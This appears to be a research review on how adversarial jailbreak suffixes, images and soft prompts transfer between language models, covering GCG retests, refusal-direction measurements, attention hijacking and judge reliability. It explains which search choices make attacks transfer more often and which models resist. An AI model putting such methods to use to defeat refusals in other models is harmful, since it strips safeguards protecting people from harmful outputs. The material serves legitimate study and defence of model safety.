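| Nothing | 1.8 | 8.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| A plain instruction to begin agreeably | 5.7 | 13.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3 | 34.5 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 31.7 |
| Vicuna and Guanaco suffix | 47.4 | 29.1 | 37.6 | 1.8 | 36.1 |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6 | 24.2 | 38.4 | 1.3 | 14.4 |
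| Success with any of the above suffixes | 86.6 | 46.9 | 47.9 | 2.1 | 66.0 |

Elsewhere in the paper they give 87.9 percent for GPT-3.5 and 53.6 percent for GPT-4, somewhat above the rates in the table.

In the last row, each request gets up to four tries, and the attack still worked on Claude 2 for only about 8 of the 388 requests. PaLM 2's answers varied from one attempt to the next, so Zou and colleagues drew eight answers to each prompt and counted a success if any of them complied. This gave PaLM 2 more chances to fail than the other models.

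Zou and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 was an unusually easy target because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers, making source and target more alike than two independent models. They also saw signs of overfitting. In the run on four source models, success on the black-box targets rose for the first half of the search and then declined, while the loss on the source models levelled off.

### Thirteen targets

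Meade and colleagues used three groups of source models from the 2023 work: Vicuna-7B alone, both Vicunas, and both Vicunas with both Guanacos. For each group they optimized three suffixes on 25 requests, then tested them on the same requests, which should favour the attack. Llama Guard, a model trained to recognize harmful text, judged the answers. They report the change in attack success rate (ASR) and count any negative change as zero.

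Six of the thirteen targets, two each from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Starling families, had been trained for safety with preference optimization, in which a model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers. On all six, the average change in ASR was close to zero for every group of source models. Results on the other targets were mixed. Suffixes from the Vicuna-only groups transferred to Guanaco-7B and Koala-7B, and those from two of the three groups had some success on MPT-7B, but suffixes mostly failed on OpenChat-3.5.

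Perhaps a suffix needs a source model as well defended as its target. To check this, Meade and colleagues optimized new suffixes on each of the six preference-optimized models and tried them on all six. The table gives the average change in ASR, in percentage points:

| Source | Gemma 2B | Gemma 7B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 13B | Starling-α | Starling-β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 50.7 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
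| Gemma 7B | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 0.0 | 2.7 | 0.0 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 9.3 | 0.0 |
| Starling-α | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 0.0 |
| Starling-β | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.0 | 32.0 |

Each figure is an average over 75 attempts (25 requests, each tried with three suffixes), so one success adds 1.3 points. In 23 of the 30 pairings of different models, the suffixes produced no gain.

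The two Llama 2 models come from the same developer and share a tokenizer, yet suffixes built on the 7B model succeeded 22 times on that model and never on the 13B model. The reverse test is less informative because suffixes built on the 13B model succeeded only 3 times in 75 on the 13B model itself, and all three successes came from one suffix.

A single suffix can work on both Llama 2 models, although searching on either one alone didn't find one. Meade and colleagues also optimized three suffixes on both models at once. Two failed completely, but the average gains across all three were 18.7 points on the 7B model and 12.0 on the 13B model. The third suffix must therefore have worked on about 14 of the 25 requests on the 7B model and 9 on the 13B model, which is better than any suffix optimized on the 13B model alone did there.

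Meade and colleagues make the same distinction, claiming only that GCG does not reliably find transferable suffixes on preference-optimized models, not that none exist. They also ran only three runs per source group, so chance could affect the result. If one run in five produced a suffix that transferred well, all three runs would fail to produce one about half the time.

Starling-α was the easiest target of the six. Suffixes from Starling-β gained more on it than its own suffixes did, and suffixes from OpenChat-3.5, which uses the same prompt format, gained 54.7 points. Suffixes from Starling-α did not transfer to Starling-β, the stricter of the two models. Starling-β gives harmful answers to 1.0 percent of plain requests on average across five test sets, compared with 2.9 percent for Starling-α. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*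 (2025) similarly reports that suffixes transferred better from a more aligned Llama 3.2 model to a less aligned Qwen model than in the other direction. The Gemma pair does not fit this pattern, because the 7B model is stricter but suffixes transferred only from the 2B model to the 7B.

Meade and colleagues got similar results with two other attacks, neither of which uses gradients. BEAST builds a suffix one token at a time, choosing from tokens to which the source model assigns high probability, and AutoDAN evolves a population of readable prompts. When optimized on Vicuna models, both attacks transferred inconsistently and did especially badly on the preference-optimized targets.

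This is weaker evidence than the GCG results, because the attacks also did worse on their source model than the papers introducing them had reported. The BEAST paper reported a 95 percent success rate on Vicuna-7B for the requests used in the search, while Meade and colleagues averaged 33 percent. Success on the source model was also a poor guide to success on other models. AutoDAN prompts optimized on Vicuna-7B succeeded 47 percent of the time on that model, 97 percent on Guanaco-7B and never on Llama 2 7B.

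### How both papers can be right

Meade and colleagues also repeated part of the 2023 experiment as closely as they could. They optimized three suffixes on the Vicuna and Guanaco models for 500 steps and tested them on 388 new requests. They counted any answer without a refusal phrase as a success and reported the best suffix's success rate for each target model. The success rate on Vicuna-7B was 91.0 percent, compared with 91.8 percent in 2023. The rates for Vicuna-13B and Guanaco-7B were at least 83 percent in both studies.

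The new suffixes were built on those three models, so the results there only confirm that the search works. MPT-7B was the only other target with a published rate to compare, and the suffixes succeeded on 87.6 percent of requests, above the 65.3 percent reported in 2023. Meade and colleagues then tried the same suffixes on Llama 2 7B, for which they found no transfer rate in the original paper. None of the suffixes worked on any of the 388 requests.

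The same batch of suffixes thus looks highly transferable on MPT-7B and useless on Llama 2. Meade and colleagues conclude that their findings differ from the 2023 ones because of the choice of targets, not a difference in procedure. The repeat also addresses the possible objection that the searches in their main experiment, which averaged about 1,730 steps, could have overfit to the source models. Searches of 500 steps did no better against Llama 2.

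Averaging success rates across suffixes also makes transfer look worse than reporting only the best suffix does. If three suffixes succeed on 0, 10 and 50 percent of requests, the average is 20 percent and the best is 50 percent. An attacker who tries all three on each request will do at least as well as the best. The average is the expected success rate of a suffix from one run of GCG, but the best rate matters more to someone who can test several suffixes on the target before using one.

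The claim of universality held up much better in the retest. A suffix can work on a wide range of requests even if it depends on one model. Suffixes optimized on Gemma 2B raised that model's ASR by 50.7 points on the original 25 requests, 65.3 points on 25 new requests from the same collection, and 36.7 points on 100 requests from a different source. Suffixes from several fine-tuned models also worked on requests about new subjects, although Meade and colleagues caution that the requests were similar in length and style.

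### Preference optimization or something else

Supervised fine-tuning is a simpler way to make a model refuse. The developer trains the model to imitate example answers, including refusals. Meade and colleagues tested several models trained this way, including one they made by training the base version of Llama 2 7B on answers from the chat version.

On plain requests, this imitator looked as safe as the original. It gave harmful answers to only 0.2 percent of them on average, fewer than Starling-β. But after only 100 steps of direct optimization with GCG, suffixes raised its attack success rate by 40 points or more, while on the Llama 2 chat model and Starling-β they did not raise the rate at all. Across 21 groups of source models, the best transferred suffixes also worked far better on some fine-tuned models, such as Koala-7B, than on those two.

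The one controlled test doesn't show that learning from comparisons makes a model robust. Meade and colleagues trained the same 1.3B model on the same data in two ways, by fine-tuning and by DPO, a form of preference optimization. Without an attack, the DPO version gave fewer harmful answers (2.8 percent, compared with 8.3), but GCG broke both versions about equally fast and often. Meade and colleagues suggest that the model or its training data may have been too small for DPO to work properly. Several of the robust models had also benefited from extensive testing by people trying to break them, which could matter as much as the training method.

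The models' system messages also differed. In the main experiment, Llama 2, Starling and OpenChat received one telling them to avoid harmful content, while Vicuna and Guanaco received one asking only for helpful, detailed and polite answers. This might help explain why OpenChat resisted transfer despite having no preference optimization for safety. It can't be the only reason, because Gemma resisted with no system message, and attacks quickly succeeded against the imitator of Llama 2 even though it had trained with the protective message.

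Llama 2 also looks less robust in the 2023 paper. Zou and colleagues optimized a suffix on the 7B model and reported success on 84 percent of unseen requests. Meade and colleagues averaged 44.0 points on the requests used in the search, even when they scored answers by refusal phrases. The retest is therefore better evidence of Llama 2's resistance to suffixes from other models than of its resistance to a determined attacker with access to its weights.

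### How the judge changes the rate

When Meade and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with a search for refusal phrases, the gain from Llama 2 7B's own suffixes rose from 29.3 to 44.0 points. The gain rose from 4.0 to 12.0 for the 13B model but fell from 50.7 to 42.7 for Gemma 2B. One likely reason for the fall is that the list of refusal phrases includes words such as "illegal" and "unethical", so an answer that complies but adds a warning counts as a refusal.

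Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, measured how large the effect can be. They ran GCG directly on Vicuna-7B with 50 requests and scored the answers in three ways:

| Judge | Plain request | With GCG | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence of refusal phrases | 30% | 90% | 60 points |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 4% | 36% | 32 points |
| Chat model rating refusal, detail and plausibility | 24% | 34% | 10 points |

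Vicuna is both source and target here, so no transfer is involved. Yet the measured effect of the same attack ranges from 60 points down to 10 (five requests), depending on the judge. A transfer study that used the most lenient judge could report a large success from answers that another judge would mostly reject.

The gain from a suffix also depends on the baseline, which is how often the model complies without one. Koala-7B complied with 32 percent of the plain requests in Meade and colleagues' main experiment, so no suffix could raise its ASR by more than 68 points. In the 2023 results, GPT-4 answered 8.0 percent of plain requests and 34.5 percent with the best single suffix, a gain of 26.5 points. Repeating a plain request can also raise the baseline. Nguyen and colleagues sent each unchanged request to Llama 2 7B 100 times at an ordinary sampling setting. Every request got at least one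 answer without a refusal phrase, and for half of the requests the chat-model judge rated at least one answer successful.

Using a more capable judge doesn't settle the matter. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges, including a later version of Llama Guard, with 6,642 human labels of answers to jailbreaks. On average the judges did only slightly better than chance. But these cases were unusually hard, because the researchers labelled only answers that another automated judge had already marked as harmful, which excluded most ordinary refusals, and those are easier to recognize.

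Meade and colleagues compared Llama Guard's judgments with human labels on 256 answers to suffixes from the Vicuna pair and found an agreement of 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They did not check whether harmful answers were relevant to the request, so toxic rambling could count as a success. Such mistakes inflate success rates, so only missed successes could produce the zeros in their results. But successes were also rare under the refusal-phrase judge. Suffixes from Llama 2 7B worked once in 75 attempts on the 13B model, and suffixes from the 13B model never worked on the 7B.

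### Targets that change behind the interface

Testing on commercial chatbots has further problems that a better judge can't fix. Zou and colleagues noticed that Claude's chat website seemed to filter text before the model saw it, while the version for developers did not. Some of their suffixes may therefore have failed on the website when they would have worked on the model alone. They also got Claude 2 to answer at least one harmful request by first playing a word game that substituted other words for the request's key terms, so the 2.1 percent covers only the automated attack, not everything an attacker could do.

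Before publishing, Zou and colleagues shared their results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected their printed examples to stop working. Meade and colleagues later reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. OpenAI might have patched its models or changed its filters and hidden instructions in the meantime, and outsiders can't tell which, so Meade and colleagues based their conclusions on open models. The success on GPT-3.5 still shows that preference optimization does not guarantee protection, because OpenAI had trained that model this way too.

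Transferred suffixes have worked less well on more recent systems. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), suffixes from Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2 percent of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, though that study tested prompt injections rather than jailbreaks.

### Moving the suffix to the front

Most transfer tests leave GCG's tokens at the end of the request. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tried the same tokens at the beginning as well, using five open models and 100 requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The first number in each cell below is the success rate in percent with the tokens at the end, where GCG had optimized them. The second is the success rate when an attack that worked in either position is counted as a success.

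| Source | DeepSeek 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Llama 2 7B | Vicuna 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 11 / 12 | 0 / 0 | 33 / 39 | 0 / 0 | 25 / 61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19 / 27 | 45 / 46 | 34 / 43 | 0 / 0 | 15 / 52 |
| Mistral 7B | 11 / 13 | 1 / 1 | 94 / 94 | 0 / 0 | 19 / 63 |
| Llama 2 7B | 20 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 44 / 59 | 40 / 41 | 24 / 73 |
| Vicuna 7B | 10 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 34 / 44 | 0 / 0 | 91 / 97 |

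The second number counts two tries per request, so it would probably be higher even if position made no difference. But extra tries don't explain the results on Vicuna. With suffixes from Llama 2, the rate on Vicuna rose from 24 to 73 percent. The additional 49 requests failed with the tokens at the end but succeeded with them at the beginning. Tokens at the beginning therefore worked on at least 49 of the 100 requests, more than twice the 24 that worked at the end, where GCG had optimized them.

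Eddoubi and colleagues do not report how often the models answered the same requests with no attack. Vicuna might have answered some of those 49 anyway, and gibberish might interfere less at the beginning of a request than at the end. Testing random tokens at the beginning would help separate this possibility from a real effect of the attack.

Another experiment used GCG to optimize tokens as a prefix from the start. This raised success on Qwen2.5 from 45 to 60 percent, but neither prefixes nor suffixes consistently transferred better to other models. With two tries, prefixes optimized on Qwen2.5 succeeded on 56 percent of requests on Mistral, compared with 43 percent for suffixes. For attacks optimized on Llama 2, suffixes transferred better than prefixes to all four other models.

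Neither method helped much against Llama 2. Attacks built on DeepSeek, Qwen2.5, Mistral or Vicuna succeeded on at most 1 percent of requests, whether GCG had optimized them as prefixes or suffixes. Eddoubi and colleagues found the same near-total failure on this target as Meade and colleagues, even though they used a different judge and a different selection of requests, and three of their four source models were new.

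## Two networks with the same outputs and different internals

Llama 2 7B and 13B both refuse ordinary harmful requests, yet suffixes built on the 7B model had no effect on the 13B model. Perhaps the two models reach similar answers through different internal computations. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* (first version October 2025) examines how much such a difference can explain. It mainly claims that attacks on a model's input transfer readily, while attacks on the numbers inside a model transfer only if the other model arranges its numbers similarly.

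Altered images often transfer between image classifiers, and text jailbreaks sometimes transfer between language models. The researchers began by asking why nearly all attempts to transfer image jailbreaks between vision-language models, which take images as well as text, had failed.

### The same function in different coordinates

Take a network that turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), called its representation. It then multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

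f(x) = w · φ(x).

The output might measure how inclined the model is to comply with a request. Now build a second network using an invertible matrix Q. Its representation is Q⁻¹φ(x) and its weights are Qᵀw, where Qᵀ is Q with rows and columns exchanged. For any vector v, (Qᵀw) · v equals w · (Qv), so the second network's output is

(Qᵀw) · (Q⁻¹φ(x)) = w · (QQ⁻¹φ(x)) = w · φ(x).

The two networks produce the same output for every input. If an attacker changes the input from x to x′, both outputs change by f(x′) − f(x), whatever Q is, so an input attack that works on one network works equally well on the other.

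Suppose instead that the attacker reaches inside and adds a vector δ to the representation. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by (Qᵀw) · δ, which equals w · (Qδ). The attack carries over in full only if

w · (Qδ) = w · δ.

For example, suppose the first network has the representation (3, 5) and weights (1, 0), so it outputs 3. The second network stores the same numbers in reverse order, as (5, 3), and has weights (0, 1), so it also outputs 3. Adding (4, 0) to each representation raises the first network's output to 7 but leaves the second's at 3.

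How much carries over in general depends on Q. The researchers calculated it for a random rotation, which stands for two networks whose internal coordinates have nothing to do with each other. Let θ be w scaled to length 1. If the attacker can add a vector of limited length, the most damaging choice points along θ. The share of the damage that reaches the second network is then

R = θ · (Qθ).

A random rotation sends θ to a random point on the sphere of vectors of length 1, so R behaves like one coordinate of a random unit vector. It is positive as often as negative, which makes its mean zero. The squares of all H coordinates add up to 1 and no coordinate is special, so the average of R² is 1/H, and this is the variance. Large values are extremely rare:

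P(|R| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−(H − 1)t²/2).

Several language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters have H = 4096. For these models, the expected size of R is about 0.012. A change that moves the first network's output by 100 therefore typically moves the second's by about 1, and half the time it moves it in the wrong direction. The chance that R reaches 0.1 in size is below 3 in a billion.

The calculation gives the extreme case, in which the two networks' internals are unrelated and everything else is equal. Real networks are not random rotations of one another, as the researchers acknowledge, and two real models never compute exactly the same function.

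### Soft prompts

In a soft prompt attack, the attacker adjusts a list of embedding vectors by gradient descent and places them before the embeddings of the request. GCG has to choose real tokens, but these vectors need not match any token, so the attacker can't type them into a chatbot. To try them on another model, a researcher needs access to that model's internals, and its embeddings must have the same length.

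The researchers optimized soft prompts of 80 vectors to make a model agree to harmful requests. They used eight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, grouped by embedding size (2,048, 4,096 or 5,120 numbers). They then tried each prompt on the other models in its group. Across five random seeds, the prompts almost never transferred. The attack was also unstable, and some seeds failed even on the source model, which the researchers say limits their conclusions.

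In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on three different datasets and saved a copy every 200 steps. The internal representations of these 13 closely related models remained very similar. Soft prompts transferred consistently between them and often worked as well as they did on the source model.

Both results fit the derivation, since a small amount of fine-tuning leaves Q close to a matrix that changes nothing. But neither result separates the effect of different internals from the effect of different outputs. Fine-tuned copies of one model also have similar outputs, and independently trained models differ in both outputs and internals. A soft prompt could fail to transfer between two companies' models for either reason.

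The researchers suggest that a provider might defend a model by scrambling its internal coordinates. If the scrambling left every output the same, it could stop a soft prompt but would have no effect on a text suffix.

### Image jailbreaks that stay with their source

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (2024), Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues ran the largest of the image experiments, on more than 40 open models. In most of these models, an image encoder turns the picture into numbers, a small connector converts these into vectors like word embeddings, and a language model processes them together with the text. Schaeffer and colleagues jailbroke every model they attacked, usually in under 500 steps, with images that worked for many requests.

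The attack images had almost no effect on other models, even ones that shared the source's image encoder or language model. Attacking eight models at once took no more steps than attacking one, and the resulting image worked on all eight but on no model outside the group. Schaeffer and colleagues then tried targets that were nearly identical to the source. Claude 3 Opus rated how harmful and useful the answers were, and the source's answers scored about 87.5 percent under attack.

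| How the target differed from the source | Score on the target |
|---|---|
| Additional training data, same starting weights | Rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60% |
| Three passes over the training data instead of one | About 40%, compared with about 30% without an attack |
| Connector trained alone first, then with the language model | No transfer |

Attacks built against eight such related models together transferred strongly to a ninth, except when the ninth had the separately trained connector. Schaeffer and colleagues infer that how image information enters the language model matters a great deal.

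*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* builds on this idea. It argues that an image acts like an attack on internal representations, because each model's connector maps images into the language model's space in its own way. To test this, the researchers skipped the pixels and optimized the vectors that the connector passes to the language model. These attacks did transfer between models.

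Pixels are still inputs, so the derivation for text also applies to images. If two vision-language models computed the same function of image and text, a jailbreak image would work equally well on both, however different their connectors were. The failures therefore show that the models respond differently to these images, and the difference could plausibly arise in the connector. The test with the vectors supports this, because an attack placed deeper inside the models transferred better than one on their real input. Transfer depends on whether the two models process the attack similarly from the point where it enters. The models in the two-network example compute the same function of x but different functions of the representation.

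Connectors can't be the whole explanation, because Chameleon models have none. They convert images into tokens and process them in one sequence with the text. *Gradient-based Jailbreak Images for Multimodal Fusion Models* (2024) optimized images on Chameleon-7B and tested them with 80 new requests. The images succeeded on up to 72.5 percent of the requests on Chameleon-7B but on none on Chameleon-30B. On LLaVA-1.6, which has the three-part design, they raised the success rate from 8.8 to 10.0 percent, or one extra request. GCG text optimized on Chameleon-7B raised LLaVA's rate by as much as 32.5 points in the best of three settings, but in the worst setting the rate was lower than with no attack.

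Some of the failure may come from the method. Converting an image to tokens blocks the gradient, so the researchers trained small networks to stand in for that step. Images made with one of these networks succeeded 70 percent of the time on Chameleon-7B itself, but none succeeded when the researchers restored the normal conversion.

Another explanation, from Schaeffer and colleagues, is that images give the search too much freedom. The number of possible 20-token suffixes has about 100 digits, while the number of possible images at the size they used has nearly 2 million digits. With so many options, a search can find an image that works on eight models at once but still depends on peculiarities of those eight.

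Later work supports this explanation. Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, optimized a single image on one Qwen model while restricting the patterns the search could use. On AdvBench requests, the attack succeeded an average of 52 percent of the time across five other open models, compared with 6 percent for plain requests. On three small commercial models, tested with a milder set of requests, the average rose from 20 to 32 percent.

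The effect of the restrictions is clearest on a second set of requests, where Cui and colleagues removed them and changed nothing else. Success on the source rose from 82 to 90 percent, while the average on four other models fell from 72 to 52 percent. The accompanying text alone achieved 41 percent, so the unrestricted image added only 11 points. The models and their connectors were the same in both cases, so the choice of image accounts for the difference. The restricted images contained letter-like shapes, which Cui and colleagues suggest transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

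### Text suffixes on the same kind of model

If image attacks fail to transfer because of how images enter the model, text attacks should transfer better between the same models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* tested this by running GCG on 16 three-part vision-language models. Each suffix was optimized on a pair of models from one family, using up to 25 harmful requests, then tested on the other 14 with new requests and no image. All eight pairs produced suffixes that transferred to at least some of the other models. Success rates on individual held-out models ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

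Some successful suffixes did not make the target more likely to give the exact answer that GCG had optimized for. The target complied but worded its answer differently, so an attack can succeed even when its token-forcing loss on the target is high.

The test shows that text attacks can transfer where image attacks had failed, but its setup makes transfer fairly easy. The image encoder is unused when there is no image, and some held-out models had the same underlying language model as one of the attacked pair. For example, one pair included a Gemma model, and the held-out models included a Gemma of the same size with a different image encoder. Schaeffer and colleagues also note that building a vision-language model can accidentally undo some of the language model's safety training, which would make all 16 models easier to attack than the chat models in the retest by Meade and colleagues.

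An adversarial suffix changes only the input, so it would work equally well on any model that computed the same function as the model it was built on. If it fails on another model, the two models must respond differently to that text. A difference in internal coordinates alone could not cause the failure.

The study's later abstract attributes text's advantage to a "shared, discrete tokenizer", but model families often use different tokenizers. An attacker can send the same text to every target, but the tokenizer is part of the function each model computes, so two models can also differ in how they tokenize that text.

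A small difference between two models can be enough to make an attack fail. *Snare* (2026) reports that suffixes optimized on a base model stopped working after its developers added a small set of trained weights. But they trained those weights as a defence, so ordinary fine-tuning may have a much weaker effect.

### Whether the search seeks out the differences

The winner's curse suggests that a gradient search guided only by the source model will favour strings on which the source and target disagree. Several results support this inference, but no experiment described here checks it by comparing how much the two models disagree on optimized suffixes and on random gibberish of the same length.

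Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) examined which words affect a model's reading of a request's intent in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Jailbreaking Attacks*. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the intent, deleted the prompt's tokens one at a time, and measured how far the prediction changed. In one example, a suffix that GCG had optimized on Llama 2 7B accounted for 63 percent of the total effect on that model, but only 35 percent on Llama 2 13B. The harmful words in the request regained much of their influence on the larger model, which refused.

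Swapping the two halves of the suffix cut its share on the 7B model itself to 40 percent. The suffix evidently relied on a precise arrangement of tokens, as one would expect if the search had fitted it closely to that model. Lin and colleagues call this overfitting, though a worked example on one request can only illustrate it. In their broader results, suffixes from the 7B model did work on some other models. Judged by refusal phrases, they succeeded on 1.4 percent of requests on Llama 2 13B and 96.1 percent on a Mistral model, so whatever the search exploited was much more common in some models than in others.

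Changing an attack's search method can also change how well it transfers, with little effect on its success against the source model. In *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026), a broader search raised one GCG-style attack's average success on other models from 46.2 to 60.0 percent, while success on the source only rose from 71.5 to 72.5 percent. Like the image results from Cui and colleagues, this suggests that many attacks work about equally well on the source model, and that the search determines whether the attacker finds one that depends heavily on that model.

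Research on image classifiers had found a similar pattern years earlier. *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (2017) reports that a standard attack gradually became less successful on models it had not used as the number of steps increased to ten. A version that carried over part of each step's direction to the next kept its success high. Zou and colleagues also saw transfer decline in the second half of a GCG run. But *Investigating Top-k White-Box and Transferable Black-box Attack* (2022) describes settings in which more steps improved transfer, so a longer search does not always make an attack more specific to the source model.

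Some of the weaknesses that a search finds in the source model will also exist in the target. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* found that attacks built on one classifier more often fooled the architectures that learned more from the brittle patterns that classifier used.

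## Ten thousand suffixes per model and the direction of refusal

A suffix that jailbreaks two models has to stop both from refusing. Researchers can measure refusal inside a model, so they can check what successful suffixes change there. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* does this on a large scale. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues posted it in October 2025 and published a revised version in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

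### The refusal direction

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates it at every layer of the network. These numbers are the model's activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations just before the answer in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model they computed

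v = (average activations on harmful requests) − (average activations on harmless requests).

This is the refusal direction. To test whether it controls refusal, they erased it. If a is a list of activations, they replaced a with

a − (a · v / |v|²) v,

which removes the part of a that lies along v. The models then answered harmful requests that they had refused before. Adding v to the activations had the opposite effect, and one model refused to list the benefits of yoga.

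Arditi and colleagues also studied one GCG suffix on one small Qwen model, using 128 harmful requests. With the suffix, the activations aligned with v about as weakly as they did for harmless requests. Random suffixes of the same length had no such effect. A single suffix can't show whether suffixes that suppress v more strongly also work on more requests. Testing that takes thousands of suffixes that vary widely in how many requests they work on.

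### Three measurements

Ball and colleagues recorded activations at the end of the instruction, in the layer where v most strongly affected the model's behaviour. Here, a denotes the activations on a request alone, and b denotes the activations on the same request with a suffix.

Refusal connectivity measures how strongly the request activates the refusal direction by itself:

a · v.

Suffix push measures how far the suffix moves the activations against that direction:

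a · v − b · v.

Orthogonal shift measures how far the suffix moves them sideways. It is the length of what remains of the movement b − a after removing the part along v:

|(b − a) − ((b − a) · v / |v|²) v|.

Suppose activations have only two coordinates, and harmful requests average (3, 2) and harmless ones (2, 2). Then v is (1, 0), and the dot product with v is the first coordinate. A request at (4, 1) has a refusal connectivity of 4. A suffix that moves it to (1, 2) has a push of 3 and an orthogonal shift of 1. Another suffix that moves it to (3, 5) has a push of 1 and an orthogonal shift of 4.

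Real activations have thousands of coordinates, so there are thousands of sideways directions. The orthogonal shift is a length and doesn't distinguish between them.

### The experiment

The four models were Qwen2.5 3B, Vicuna 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.2 1B. For each model, Ball and colleagues ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 harmful requests, changing the random seed each time. They then tried each of the 10,000 suffixes on the 99 requests it was not built for, which gives 990,000 observations per model. Most of the study's evidence is of this kind, showing transfer between requests within one model.

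A larger Llama model judged the answers. A research assistant checked 2,000 of its judgments and disagreed with 27. Even if all 27 were false successes, they would be under 5 percent of the 557 answers that the judge marked as jailbroken.

Ball and colleagues then fitted mixed-effects logistic regressions. A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of success from a weighted sum of the measurements. The mixed-effects version also allows for some requests being easier to jailbreak, and some suffixes being stronger, for unmeasured reasons. This matters because the observations are far from independent. Each suffix appears 99 times and each target request 9,900 times, so there are only 100 different values of refusal connectivity per model, despite the large number of observations.

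### What predicted success

Ball and colleagues found that the similarity between two requests accounted for at most 4.8 percent of the variation in whether a suffix built for one worked on the other. They measured similarity in two ways, with the model's own activations and with a separate model that compares sentences.

The other measurements did much better. These are the results when a regression includes all three at once, with interactions between them:

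| | Qwen2.5 3B | Vicuna 13B | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.2 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal connectivity | −1.29 | −4.85 | −1.38 | −0.18 |
| Suffix push | 3.05 | 3.45 | 3.61 | 1.06 |
| Orthogonal shift | 0.29 | −0.78 | −0.28 | 0.53 |
| Variation explained by the measurements | 69% | 50% | 59% | 19% |
| Variation explained when differences between requests and suffixes are added | 84% | 87% | 83% | 66% |

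Each coefficient in the first three rows is the change in the log-odds of success when a measurement rises by one standard deviation. All are statistically significant except the −0.18 for Llama 3.2. A coefficient of 3.05 multiplies the odds by about 21, and one of 1.06 by about 3.

How much a stronger push raises the probability of success depends on the starting probability. For a typical request and suffix on Qwen, the fitted model gives a 3 percent chance of success when all three measurements are average, and 39 percent when the push is one standard deviation higher. On Llama 3.2, the same change raises the chance from 0.14 to 0.41 percent, so even suffixes with a strong push usually fail there.

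Refusal connectivity on its own predicted success only for Vicuna, but it became important for Qwen and Llama 2 once the regression also included the push. The definitions suggest why. If success depends on where the activations end up, a request that starts further along v should be harder to jailbreak with a given push. In the two-dimensional example, a push of 3 takes a request from 4 to 1, but one that starts at 6 only to 3. The negative signs in the first row fit this explanation.

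When Ball and colleagues tested the orthogonal shift alone, it had a positive effect on all four models. For Llama 2, its coefficient fell from 2.54 to −0.28 in the joint regression. Suffixes that push hard against refusal presumably also tend to shift activations orthogonally, so the coefficient for the shift alone included some of the push's effect. In the joint regression, the shift has a positive effect on Qwen and Llama 3.2 and a negative effect on the other two.

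Adding similarity between requests to the joint regression changed the explained share of variation by less than two percentage points on every model.

### Changing the request and the loss

A correlation between push and success could arise because some other property of a suffix causes both. Ball and colleagues therefore tried two interventions.

They had Vicuna reword each request ten times and checked whether versions less aligned with v were easier to jailbreak. The correlations had the expected sign but were small, −0.08 on Qwen and −0.18 on Llama 3.2, so the change in alignment accounted for about 1 and 3 percent of the variation. The rewordings could also place a request in a hypothetical scenario, which might make it easier to jailbreak for other reasons.

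They also changed GCG's loss on Llama 3.2 to reward a larger push. They made 100 suffixes for each of 20 requests and tried every suffix on all 20. Ordinary GCG succeeded in 552 of 40,000 attempts. The best of six settings of the new loss succeeded in 855, but two settings did worse than ordinary GCG. Rewarding the orthogonal shift raised the number of successes from 29 to 53 of 2,000 attempts at the best setting, but only 2 attempts succeeded at the strongest setting.

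These gains support a causal role for the push, although the rates stayed near 2 percent. One attempt in 20 used the request its suffix was built on, so some of the gain may come from better direct attacks rather than better transfer.

Amplifying refusal along v gives stronger evidence that it matters to GCG. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes a defence for Falcon-Mamba, a language model with a different architecture from the others here. The defence amplifies the refusal direction whenever a detector flags a request as harmful, and it reduced GCG's success rate on 100 requests from 22 to 6 percent.

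*Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traces the effect of gibberish suffixes on the activations to attention, the mechanism that carries information from one token to another. Chat models place a few formatting tokens between the user's message and the answer. On Gemma 2 2B, blocking attention from the suffix to those tokens made nearly every successful jailbreak fail. Copying the attention output at those tokens from a successful attack into a failed one made most of the failed attacks succeed.

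Ben-Tov and colleagues then measured how much of the attention output at the last formatting token came from the suffix. Across 350 suffixes, this share had a correlation of 0.55 with the number of requests a suffix worked on. This is compatible with the push, because if the suffix crowds out the harmful request at the point where the answer begins, less of the signal for refusal gets through. Arditi and colleagues had seen something similar in their one example, where the attention components that contributed most to v shifted from the request to the suffix.

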